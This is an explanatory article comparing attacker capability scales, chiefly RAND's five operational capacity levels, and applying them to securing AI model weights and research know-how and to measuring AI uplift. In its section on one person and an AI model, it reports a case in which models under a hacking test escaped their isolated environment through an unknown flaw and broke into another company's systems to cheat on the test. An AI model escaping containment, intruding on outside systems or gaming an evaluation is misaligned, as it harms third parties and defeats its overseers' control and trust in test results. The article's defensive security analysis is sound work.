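# Matching attacker capability levels to money, skill and computing power

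## What attacker levels are and why they carry budgets

An attacker level is a step on a scale that ranks attacks by the resources behind them. The lowest step usually describes a lone amateur with a few days to spare, and the highest describes a national intelligence agency that works for years on one target. Most scales give quantities for each step, such as the number of people, the time or the money. Engineers who protect power plants and computer networks have used such scales for decades. AI companies now use them too, to decide how well to guard their models against theft and to judge how much a model could help someone plan an attack. They have adopted one scale in particular, the five operational capacity levels that RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew up for protecting AI models.

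### Choosing whom to defend against

Duggan, Thomas and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, argued in *Categorizing Threat* (2007) that electricity companies and other operators of critical infrastructure could not prepare for every attacker. They thought hostile groups were multiplying too fast for anyone to list what each could do and build defences against each one. The government also kept most of its detailed knowledge of the more dangerous groups secret, so the companies that needed it could not read it. Duggan and colleagues proposed dividing the whole range of attackers into a few levels, using attributes that an analyst can measure. An intelligence agency could then tell a utility what level of attacker to expect without naming the group.

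In *An Adversary's View of Your Digital System*, another Sandia team, McCrory, Parks and Hutchinson, proposed that designers start from the question "Secure from whom?", because a wrong answer leads to too much protection or too little, and both are expensive. Even for nuclear power plants, the subject of their paper, they thought it unreasonable to protect every part of the plant's systems to the same standard.

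An imaginary company of eighty people sells appointment software to dentists. Its managers can be sure that amateurs will try to break into its servers every week. A criminal gang might try to steal the patient records once every few years. A foreign intelligence agency could very likely get in, but it has little reason to try, and keeping it out would cost more than the company earns. The managers decide to stop the amateurs and most lone professionals, slow down gangs, and accept the remaining risk. If the company later trains an AI model that a foreign government wants, they will need to revisit that decision.

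*Why a Design Basis Threat?*, by Burnett, explains that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted consistent protection against sabotage at all nuclear power plants but knew of no credible threat to design a security system against. The NRC therefore created a hypothetical attacker for every plant to build against. Its glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines the result as a description of an adversary's type, composition and capabilities, which serves as the basis for a security system. The NRC has had such descriptions in its regulations since 1979, revises them when threats change, and requires plants to defend against them "with high assurance".

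### Why a level needs numbers

Two organisations will have the same attacker in mind only if the description is precise enough. The declassified text of the *Australian National Design Basis Threat* (2022), from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), requires the country's nuclear sites to withstand an armed assault by "well resourced, determined and dedicated persons" who are willing to kill and have firearms, explosives, vehicles and drones. It gives no number of attackers and no budget, so one engineer could plan for four attackers and another for forty. It is even vaguer about computer attacks, requiring protection against "cyber attack" without describing the attacker.

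Familiar labels have a similar weakness. In *Cyber Threat Metrics*, Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012) complained that analysts sorted attackers into "hackers", "organized crime" or "nation states", labels that called up preconceived ideas about motives and resources while hiding what the attackers could do. The table that McCrory and colleagues drew up for nuclear plants supports this complaint, because its entry for a militant opponent of nuclear power covers five of the eight levels on Sandia's scale.

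Sandia instead described attackers by attributes such as the number of technical staff, the time they can give to an attack, their knowledge and their ability to get someone inside a restricted system. Some of these attributes leave traces, and Mateski and colleagues listed evidence investigators can collect after an incident, including the date of the first activity, the date of detection, and whether the tools were new or easy to obtain. They admitted that network records don't show the size of the attacking group, so analysts have to infer it.

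Sandia left money out of its definition of a level and treated it as a "multiplier", something that can improve other attributes, because currencies change in value and a sum of money is difficult to translate into capability. Sandia also noted that an attacker who buys expertise or access outside the group is easier to detect. RAND instead gave each of its levels a ceiling in dollars, probably because a dollar figure puts wages, tools and computing time into one unit that a manager or a minister already understands.

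Money translates well into capability when the attack is to break a cipher by trying every possible key. The search divides perfectly among machines, so doubling the hardware halves the time. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated the cost of such attacks in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. For the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard, then a common American cipher, they estimated the following.

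| Attacker's outlay | Hardware | Average time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Off-the-shelf programmable chips | A year and a half |
| $300,000 | Off-the-shelf programmable chips | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom-made chips | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom-made chips | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom-made chips | 12 seconds |

The two rows at $300,000 differ by a factor of about 150 because only one of the attackers has the expertise and organisation to design and commission a chip. So even in the most favourable case, we can't predict the outcome from a budget without knowing who is spending it. Blaze and colleagues also cautioned that their figures applied only to ciphers with no shortcut. Most intrusions consist of looking for a shortcut, and no formula relates the money spent looking to the chance of finding one.

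### Actor, operation and capability

A threat actor is a person, group or state that carries out or might carry out an attack. An operation is one attack by that actor. Capability is what the operation can achieve against a given target. Everyday phrases such as "a state-level attack" fail to distinguish the three, which matters because a strong actor can run a weak operation.

RAND's levels grade operations, and each level is defined by the resources of a hypothetical reference team. An analyst places a real operation by comparing it with that team. Each level also has a title that suggests who might be behind such an operation, but RAND treats the title only as an example. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full and extends the scale from AI models to the research know-how behind them. The reference team for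 the second level is one broadly capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. That level also includes capable hacker groups when they attack without a particular target or give the attack low priority. The leading states appear at the fourth level for their standard operations and at the fifth for the handful they care about most.

A gang of ten skilled criminals might spend one afternoon attacking the dental software company, find nothing easy and move on. That would be a weak operation by a highly capable attacker. A company that plans its defences around the gang's reputation will overspend if the gang never spends more than that afternoon, but one that plans only for an afternoon will be underprotected if the gang stays for three months.

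The budget in a level's definition covers the specific operation and does not include infrastructure the attacker already has. Attack infrastructure means the servers, internet addresses, hijacked machines and ready-made software that an attacker works from and hides behind. States in particular own a lot of it and reuse it repeatedly. RAND therefore warned against judging states by what an attack would cost someone starting from nothing.

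Capability depends on the target as much as on the attacker. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. When the maker of the software learns of a flaw, it normally issues a fix, and attackers then target owners who have not installed it. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know about, so no fix exists (the maker has had zero days to produce one). An operation has to rely on somebody's mistake unless it has a zero-day, which may get it into a well-maintained system.

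Mistakes are common, though, which limits what anyone can conclude from a successful attack. Mateski and colleagues pointed out that an attacker at the bottom of their scale may reach the same objective as one at the top through an unprotected flaw, good timing or luck. RAND therefore expressed capability as a likelihood. It asked experts how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed with a given method against an average technology company with only basic security. The experts had to consider whether the flaw would be there, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would think the attempt worth the cost and risk.

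### What the levels are used for

The oldest use of attacker levels is to set security requirements. RAND pairs each of its five levels of operation with a security level, the protection that would probably stop such operations. It had AI companies in mind, several of which had published policies promising tighter security as their models became more dangerous. The policies often specified which threat actors that security should keep out. If each company decides privately what such a promise requires, two companies can make the same promise and build very different defences, and a government cannot tell which has kept its word. RAND worried that a stolen AI model could harm many other people, whereas an ordinary firm that misjudges its attackers mostly harms itself.

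Levels also help researchers test AI models for uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the idea with a ladder and a gate. The ladder's rungs are resources such as expertise, money, materials, equipment and access, and the gate is the point at which some harmful outcome becomes feasible. A state or a criminal organisation already has many rungs, while a novice has few. An AI model adds some of the missing rungs but not all of them. For example, it may explain how to enrich uranium, but the attacker still has no centrifuges. CSIS therefore recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. A single score for the model wouldn't capture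 these differences, since the same skill may be useless to a novice, decisive for a small expert group, and nothing new to a state.

The third use is risk estimation, which depends on the number of attempts as well as their quality. RAND notes that its scores describe one operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises when many operations of the same level are likely. If *n* independent operations each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, fifty weak operations with a 5% chance each have about a 92% chance of at least one success, compared with an assumed 60% for a single strong operation. Real attempts all meet the same defences, so they are not independent, and the true figure for the fifty would probably be lower. But a risk modeller who counts only the most capable attackers can still miss most of the risk. Anything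 that lets many more people run operations at a given level will raise the total risk even if the best attackers gain nothing.

### One person and an AI model

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, which read and write text, including computer code. They process text in fragments called tokens, and providers charge by the token. RAND estimates that three English words make about four tokens. Inference compute is the computing power needed to run a trained model. RAND put its cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the lone professional at RAND's second level, whose whole budget is $10,000, could buy at least two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words.

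An attacker usually rents a model through a company's online service, where the company can watch for abuse and close the account. With an open-weight model, however, the developer has published the weights, which are the parameters the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's oversight.

These developments challenge the early scales' assumption that headcount indicates skill. Mateski and colleagues wrote in 2012 that an attacker with only a handful of technical staff would not have a high level of knowledge, because so small a group has little capacity to share information or run a research programme. A person who can pay for a capable model by the token may not fit that rule. A case in July 2026 involved no human attackers at all. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had used a previously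 unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, for information that would help them cheat on the test.

RAND's third level shows the difficulty most clearly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe its reference team as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million, and who already have major attack infrastructure. RAND's wording covers any operation "comparable to" the work of that team, so one person with an AI model belongs at the third level if the model makes up for the nine missing colleagues and whatever infrastructure they would have brought. A defender who read the definition as a list of required resources would instead put that attacker near the bottom of the scale. To place the attacker correctly, the defender has to know what the model can replace and what it costs to run, and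 can't learn either by counting people.

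## RAND's five operational capacity levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) defined RAND's five operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5) to work out how AI companies could stop the theft of their models. Training one leading model had reportedly cost nearly $200 million by then, and a thief who copied its weights could run it without restrictions or monitoring. The table gives each level's reference team and its maximum budget for one operation.

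| Level and title | Reference team | Time | Budget | What the team already has | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
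| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders have access but far fewer resources) | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and similar work | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
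| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

### How to read a definition

Nevo and colleagues wrote that a level's definition overrides its title. An intelligence agency is running an OC3 operation if it gives the operation ten people, three months and infrastructure like a large gang's, even though the agency is neither a crime syndicate nor an insider.

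Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of the reference team. An operation is therefore best assigned to the lowest level whose team could match it, since a hobbyist's weekend attempt would otherwise fit all five levels. Each budget then marks the top of a range. OC3 runs from just above $10,000 to $1 million, and OC5 from just above $10 million to $1 billion, so two OC5 operations can differ in cost by a factor of nearly a hundred. Nevo and colleagues described the levels as thresholds along a continuum.

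### What the budgets imply

Nevo and colleagues consulted experts while developing the levels and later asked the same experts to review them. The chapter that defines the levels gives no calculation or data behind the headcounts and dollar amounts, which are all powers of ten, so it seems safest to treat them as order-of-magnitude judgements. Simple arithmetic shows how well the figures fit together. The last column assumes that "several" means five and that OC5's "years" means three.

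| Level | Budget compared with the level below | Headcount compared with the level below | Budget per person | Budget per person per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | – | – | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| OC2 | 10 times | The same | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| OC3 | 100 times | 10 times | $100,000 | $240,000 |
| OC4 | 10 times | 10 times | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| OC5 | 100 times | 10 times | $1 million | $333,000 |

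The budget rises a hundredfold from the lone professional to the organised gang (OC3), tenfold from the gang to a state's routine operations (OC4), and a hundredfold again from those to a state's top priorities. The team also grows tenfold between OC3 and OC4, so the budget per person stays the same. But OC4's people work for a full year rather than several months, so each has less money per month.

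One possible explanation is that the OC4 budget leaves out wages, which Nevo and colleagues do not mention at any level. Wages hardly matter at OC1 and OC2, where the attacker works alone and has no one to pay. But experienced security specialists in the United States commonly earn more than $100,000 a year, so an American team at OC4 would spend the whole $10 million on pay and have nothing left for tools, travel or bribes. A state with lower salaries could perhaps pay for both within the budget.

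It seems more natural to suppose that the agency already pays its staff and that the $10 million covers only the additional cost of this operation. RAND treats existing infrastructure in the same way. But the phrase "total budget" in the definition suggests that the $10 million includes staff costs, and the rest of the definition doesn't settle the question. If each specialist costs the agency $150,000 a year to employ, the full cost of the operation is $25 million when staff costs are counted separately and $10 million when the budget includes them. Comparing the budget with the price of running an AI model requires choosing between these readings. The choice matters less for OC5, because employing someone for three years at that rate would use a little under half of its $1 million per person.

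The definition of OC4 also specifies that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 such operations a year. At their maximum size, 100 operations would occupy 10,000 people and cost $1 billion, as much as a single OC5 operation may cost over several years. Most operations probably stay well below that size, so the real totals would be lower.

### How the experts scored each level

A defender can't tell what a team can do from its headcount and budget alone, so Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Six were government staff who worked on information security for national security agencies, and six were prominent figures in the security industry. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. More than half of the panel had therefore worked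 at the likely targets, but fewer probably had direct knowledge of state attackers.

The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. They include deceiving an employee, tampering with a supplier's software, bribery and armed break-in. The researchers included a method if they found a real case of its use, if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely.

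The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 at each level. A 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, a 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80%. Nevo and colleagues showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where the experts could debate them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are the researchers' estimates of where opinion centred rather than true averages. The researchers also disregarded any opinion that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that gangs cannot do something they have already done.

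The table below gives some of the scores, followed by two counts across all 38 methods.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software the owner has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a trained agent hired by the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
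| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *Number of methods scoring above 1* | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| *Number of methods scoring 4 or 5* | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

The largest gain comes between OC2 and OC3, where fourteen more methods rise above the lowest score. Between OC4 and OC5, the budget grows a hundredfold, but only one more method rises above that score. The extra money and expertise mostly make methods that an OC4 team could already attempt more likely to succeed.

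In these scores, a method counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker needs further steps to reach them. OC3's score of 5 for deceiving employees therefore means a better than 80% chance of succeeding at that step, not of stealing a model. If the theft took three independent steps with an 80% chance each, the gang would succeed about half the time. Most of the scores are also probably too high for a leading AI company, which should be harder to break into than the average technology company that the experts had in mind. The exceptions are the scores for methods that target a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, because the experts assumed that the company had that defence.

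### From attackers to security levels

Nevo and colleagues used the scores to decide which defences belong at each security level (SL1 to SL5). A defence against a given method starts at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. Defences against individual zero-days start at SL2 because the amateur scores 1 for finding and using one, and the lone professional scores 2. Defences against bribery start at SL3, and defences against armed break-in start at SL4.

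The cut-off somewhat overstates how secure the defender is. Nevo and colleagues describe methods with a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but such a method can still have a 15% chance of success. The rule also doesn't account for how many attempts a company should expect, and weak attackers are presumably the most numerous.

The researchers revised the security levels with the experts over several rounds instead of applying the rule mechanically, and they added requirements that no single method would justify. One of these is independent layers of security, so that a company survives the failure of any one layer. SL3 requires two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

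The claims of protection are weaker at the higher levels. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs, but Nevo and colleagues wrote only that someone could plausibly claim that an SL5 system would stop most top-priority state operations. They judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. They presented the lists of protections as a starting point for security teams, not a standard for certifying companies.

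### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 can do, but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. Their opinions varied little on ordinary computer intrusion, but widely on attacks involving physical access, suppliers or human spies, and on whether states hold large numbers of zero-days. Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible attacks specific to AI systems were.

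The experts were also split over defences. Some thought SL3 protections would be enough against every attacker, including the strongest states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. At least some of them must therefore have an unrealistic picture of what a $1 billion operation can achieve.

Secrecy probably explains much of this. Many of the national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experts with access to secret information cannot share these cases, so other experts have few to reason from. Nevo and colleagues concluded that their scores might well underestimate the threat.

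The line between OC3 and OC4 matters most to a company deciding whether to defend against states. Nevo and colleagues counted eight methods as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible higher up. Their table actually contains nine, because military takeover becomes feasible only at OC5. (In their summary they wrote of "about a dozen" methods beyond non-state attackers, which fits neither count.) The eight that become feasible at OC4 are:

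- getting a trained agent hired
- putting pressure on the company through investments or other leverage
- evading the controls on entry to its buildings
- defeating protective hardware
- armed break-in
- picking up signals that leak from equipment
- planting deliberate weaknesses in security products
- reconstructing a model from its answers

At least half of these depend more on people, premises and legal cover than on computer skills, so a gang that received $10 million would not automatically acquire them.

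### Insiders and the single scale

Insiders do not fit the scale well. A disgruntled senior researcher may have no money to spend and little hacking skill, which would put them near the bottom, but they have legitimate access to sensitive systems, which the outside teams at OC1 to OC3 lack. Nevo and colleagues placed insiders at OC3 because robust protection against them takes about as much investment as robust protection against a criminal syndicate. SL3 includes the measures needed against both threats, which overlap only in part. For example, reducing the number of people who can reach the weights protects against insiders and also hampers an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

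So insiders are ranked by how much it costs to defend against them, while other attackers are ranked by their own resources. This is convenient for planning a security budget, but it means that a company that has fully reached SL2 has not yet addressed insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that stage.

The OC3 scores also become hard to interpret. Each score reflects whichever attacker in the level is best at the method, so the OC3 column combines the gang's technical skill with the employee's access, even if no single attacker has both. For instance, direct physical access to sensitive systems scores 1 at OC2 and 3 at OC3, and insiders may well account for much of the difference. If so, a risk modeller who pairs the OC3 scores with the OC3 budget would assume that $1 million buys access that employees already have through their jobs.

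Attackers vary in funding, expertise, numbers, access and infrastructure. Nevo and colleagues combined all five into one monotonic scale, in which each level includes all the capacities of the levels below. They acknowledged that this was a simplification but thought it necessary, because AI companies had promised to tighten security in steps and needed a matching series of attackers to do so. A company that can stop OC4 attackers can also stop OC3 attackers, so the scale gives companies a clear order for improving their security. Five separate scales would describe attackers more accurately but would not provide that order.

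General security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels in recent years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Cybersecurity Framework, for example, leaves each organisation to define its own requirements. RAND accepted that fixed levels can distract a company from its particular needs, and advised readers to pick the level that best fits an attacker and adjust their defences where the fit is poor.

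This works tolerably well as long as money, skill, numbers and access tend to go together, as they usually do in a large intelligence agency. They don't for the disgruntled researcher, or for an amateur who has $1 million but doesn't know how to spend it effectively.

### Applying the levels to research know-how

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the levels, unchanged, to what they call algorithmic insights. These are the techniques and design know-how, such as an efficient training recipe, that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A thief who wants a leading model's weights has to move terabytes of data out unnoticed, whereas an insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and many employees know it from memory.

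The new panel had twenty experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed in writing. The researchers also held eight longer interviews. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack methods. Six are new and specific to insights, including looking over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of a researcher in friendly conversation. They describe the other 38 as inherited from the 2024 report, but the two lists do not match. For example, the 38 include leaks through AI coding assistants, which the 2024 report did not list, and omit its entry for password guessing.

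The experts judged several methods feasible at every level, including OC1. An amateur could plausibly obtain insights through exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deceived staff, former employees or tampering with shared software components. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this to human and organisational failures on the defender's side, which take little skill to exploit. Ten of the original 38 methods had already scored above 1 for amateurs, so the finding is not a sharp departure.

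Tampering with shared software seems to have gone from a score of 1 at OC1 in 2024 to feasible at every level in 2026. The target and the scoring both differed, so the change does not establish that amateurs had become more capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they asked for yes-or-no ratings and converted the totals to a five-point scale. A 5 on that scale probably reflects how many experts thought an attack feasible, whereas a 5 in 2024 meant a better than 80% chance of success. Readers cannot check the scores for individual methods, because the appendix cited for the full scores covers another subject.

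The change of target also means one company may need two levels of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

The panel agreed about the lower levels, as the 2024 panel had, but disagreed about the expensive measures near the top. This time the researchers could partly trace the disagreement to the experts' careers. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproofed rooms and facilities shielded against leaking signals were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential against states.

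## Other scales: single ladders, point scores and profiles

Each of RAND's levels is a fixed combination of team, time and budget. Other organisations arrange the same information differently. The US military and industrial standards bodies also use ladders, but they describe most levels in words instead of sums of money. Laboratories that certify security products add up points for each attack. Intelligence analysts, and recently an AI policy researcher, have preferred profiles, which rate an attacker separately on several attributes.

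### Ladders with and without prices

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense. Its 2013 task force report, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, ranks attackers in six tiers, mainly by what they can do with flaws in software and hardware. Attackers in the lowest tiers use flaws that are already public, those in the middle find new ones, and those at the top create flaws in otherwise sound products.

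| Tier | Attackers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | People who use other people's malicious code against known flaws | An infected email from an unknown sender |
| II | More experienced people who write their own tools for known flaws | An infected email that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | People who discover and use unknown malicious code, often to steal data and sell it | – |
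| IV | Organised, well-funded criminal or state teams that find new flaws | The Flame virus |
| V | States that plant flaws in products during design, manufacture or delivery | Tampered hardware |
| VI | States that combine hacking with all their military and intelligence powers, on a large scale | Soviet bugging of typewriters at US diplomatic missions |

The Board also put a dollar figure on each tier. This is the nominal investment an attacker needs to take part at that tier at all, whereas RAND's budget is the most that one operation may cost. The investment is small at the bottom of the ladder. The Board reported that ready-made attack toolkits cost between $40 and $4,000.

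The tiers rank attackers by what they can do, but the Board warned that strong attackers often use the simplest method that will work, partly to hide their better techniques among the mass of ordinary attacks. States may also work through criminals or other proxies, which gives a middle-tier group access to higher-tier methods. Low-tier attacks can also do harm, since the Pentagon's own test teams always got into its networks with methods from Tiers I and II.

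The typewriter case illustrates the top of the Board's scale. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen bugged machines reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The Americans searched for bugs only after a friendly intelligence service that had suffered a similar attack tipped them off. Even then, about 25 National Security Agency engineers had to work six days a week to find the bug. The Board thought it arguable that such methods would eventually compromise almost any target. In its view, Tier VI differs from Tier V mainly in having the money, people and equipment to run many of these operations at once.

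The order of the tiers depends on new flaws being expensive to find. In 2013, finding them meant paying skilled people, so the middle tiers cost more to enter than the bottom ones. If an AI model can find new flaws for the price of its tokens, one person could use Tier IV methods on roughly a Tier II budget, and the dollar figures would no longer match their tiers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates adversary capability on five levels, from very low to very high, without using prices. The scale appears in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), usually known as SP 800-30. An attacker at the top level is very sophisticated, has ample resources and can create opportunities for many coordinated attacks. One at the middle level has moderate resources, expertise and opportunities. Each level also has a range on a scale from 0 to 100, but the numbers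 do not correspond to anything an analyst could count, and the middle level covers everything from 21 to 79.

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems such as those in factories and power stations, has four security levels. The lowest protects against casual or accidental misuse. The other three protect against deliberate attackers with low, moderate and extended resources, whose skills and motivation broadly rise with their resources. IEC 62443 and RAND both abbreviate "security level" as SL, but the requirements for an SL3 power station are quite different from those for an SL3 AI company.

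Only one of these three ladders, the Defense Science Board's, includes amounts of money. A phrase like "moderate resources" doesn't need revising when prices rise or computing gets cheaper, but it leaves each reader to guess a figure, as does Australia's description of "well resourced" attackers.

### Adding up points

Governments and companies often want an independent certificate before they buy a security product such as a smartcard or firewall. Many of these certificates follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing such products. Its handbook for testers, *CEM:2022* (2022), requires them to judge how hard a suspected flaw would be to exploit. If there is doubt, the tester scores the attack for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it, and equipment. The sum is the attack potential that an attacker would need.

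GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure chips and devices, gives the lowest and highest scores for four of these factors.

- Time runs from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months.
- Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts.
- Knowledge of the product runs from 0 for public information to 11 for its most closely guarded secrets.
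- Opportunity runs from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access.

Equipment can add up to 9 more points. A total of up to 9 rates as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as beyond High.

Suppose the product is an electronic door lock. An amateur buys one and defeats it at home after seven months, using ordinary tools and public manuals. A team of experts has the same tools and manuals, but the only lock it can reach is in a guarded corridor. The team defeats it within a week.

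| Factor | Amateur at home | Experts in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than six months: 19 | Less than a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Sum** | **19 (Moderate)** | **19 (Moderate)** |

The handbook has five grades of vulnerability testing, and the fourth covers attackers of up to Moderate potential. Either attack is enough to fail a lock that claims the fourth grade. If the sum had been 20, the tester would have reported the flaw as a "residual" vulnerability and the lock could still have passed.

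The sum is useful to someone buying the lock, since it measures how much effort the lock withstands. It is much less useful for estimating how many people could open the lock, because there are far more patient amateurs than teams of experts.

AI would also affect the two attacks differently, which their shared rating of Moderate does not show. If a model let a layman do in under a week what used to take a team of experts or half a year of tinkering, the amateur's sum would fall from 19 to 1 (Basic). The team's sum would fall only to 11 (Enhanced-Basic), because the model would replace the experts but would not help with the guard.

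Money is not one of the five factors, although it can buy some of them. The relative weights of the factors are also conventions. Increasing the time an attack takes from under a week to over six months adds 18 points, while replacing a layman with several experts adds only 8. A certifier who thought expertise was scarcer than patience would choose different weights, which would change how some attacks rank.

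Smartcard testers score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of carrying it out. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), which European certification bodies share, requires this distinction because an attack that took great skill to discover may become easy to repeat once somebody publishes a script. The final score adds the two parts together. By GlobalPlatform's figures, finding a flaw scores 13 points for time and expertise if it takes several experts more than four months. Exploiting it scores 3 more if a layman can do it in less than a day. A risk modeller would probably prefer to use the 3 points alone, because nobody has to repeat the work behind the other 13.

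Scores from different schemes are hard to compare. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, treats access to sample devices and the window of opportunity as separate factors, for a total of six. The international standards organisation published a new edition of the general methodology in May 2026 (ISO, 2026).

The method also suits products better than networks. GlobalPlatform noted that remote attacks matter more for connected devices than for smartcards, that owners of connected devices often install security updates, and that testers have not really considered attacks made up of several parts. An intrusion into a company nearly always has several parts. The attacker may deceive an employee, take over a server months later and copy the files months after that, with different people and tools each time.

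### Keeping the ratings separate

Sandia's generic threat matrix, which Duggan and colleagues proposed in 2007, is partly a ladder and partly a set of profiles. It has eight levels, with the most capable attacker at level 1, and each level is a row of seven ratings. Three describe the attacker's commitment: intensity, stealth and the time available. The other four describe resources: technical staff, knowledge of computer attacks, knowledge of physical attacks, and access. The ratings do not all rise with overall capability. Level 2 has better knowledge of physical attacks than level 3 but weaker knowledge of computer attacks. An analyst who passes on only the level number, rather than the whole row, loses that detail.

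STIX 2.1, a standard format in which companies and governments exchange information about attacks, in principle separates skill from resources. One list of terms describes sophistication, from "none" through "intermediate" and "expert" to "innovator" and "strategic". Another describes resources, from "individual" and "club" through "team" and "organization" to "government". A highly skilled attacker working alone can therefore be rated "expert" for sophistication and "individual" for resources. RAND cited an earlier version of STIX as a description of some of the attributes that it then merged into one scale.

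In practice, the separation between skill and resources is incomplete. The definitions of the three highest STIX terms for sophistication closely follow the Defense Science Board's Tiers III, IV and V, so an "innovator" typically has good funding as well as skill. The terms in both lists work as labels for sharing reports. Neither list contains any figures, so an analyst planning a test around an "advanced" attacker would still have to decide how much money and time to allow.

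### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, tried to supply those details for people who test AI models. The paper began as a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It especially addresses developers of open-weight models, because they cannot recall a model after release. Zhang found that developers' safety policies described attackers inconsistently and often vaguely, and argued that two laboratories could seem to measure the same risk while imagining different attackers.

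When assessors each choose their own attributes, their ratings can disagree, as they do in finance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, whom Zhang cites, compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental and social conduct. The correlations between agencies ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in the choice of attributes accounted for 38% of the divergence.

Zhang's own list has six attributes. Five have five tiers each, and operational infrastructure has four.

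| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types requests into existing services | Makes breakthroughs that others thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more that keeps its knowledge when people leave |
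| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | More than six months |

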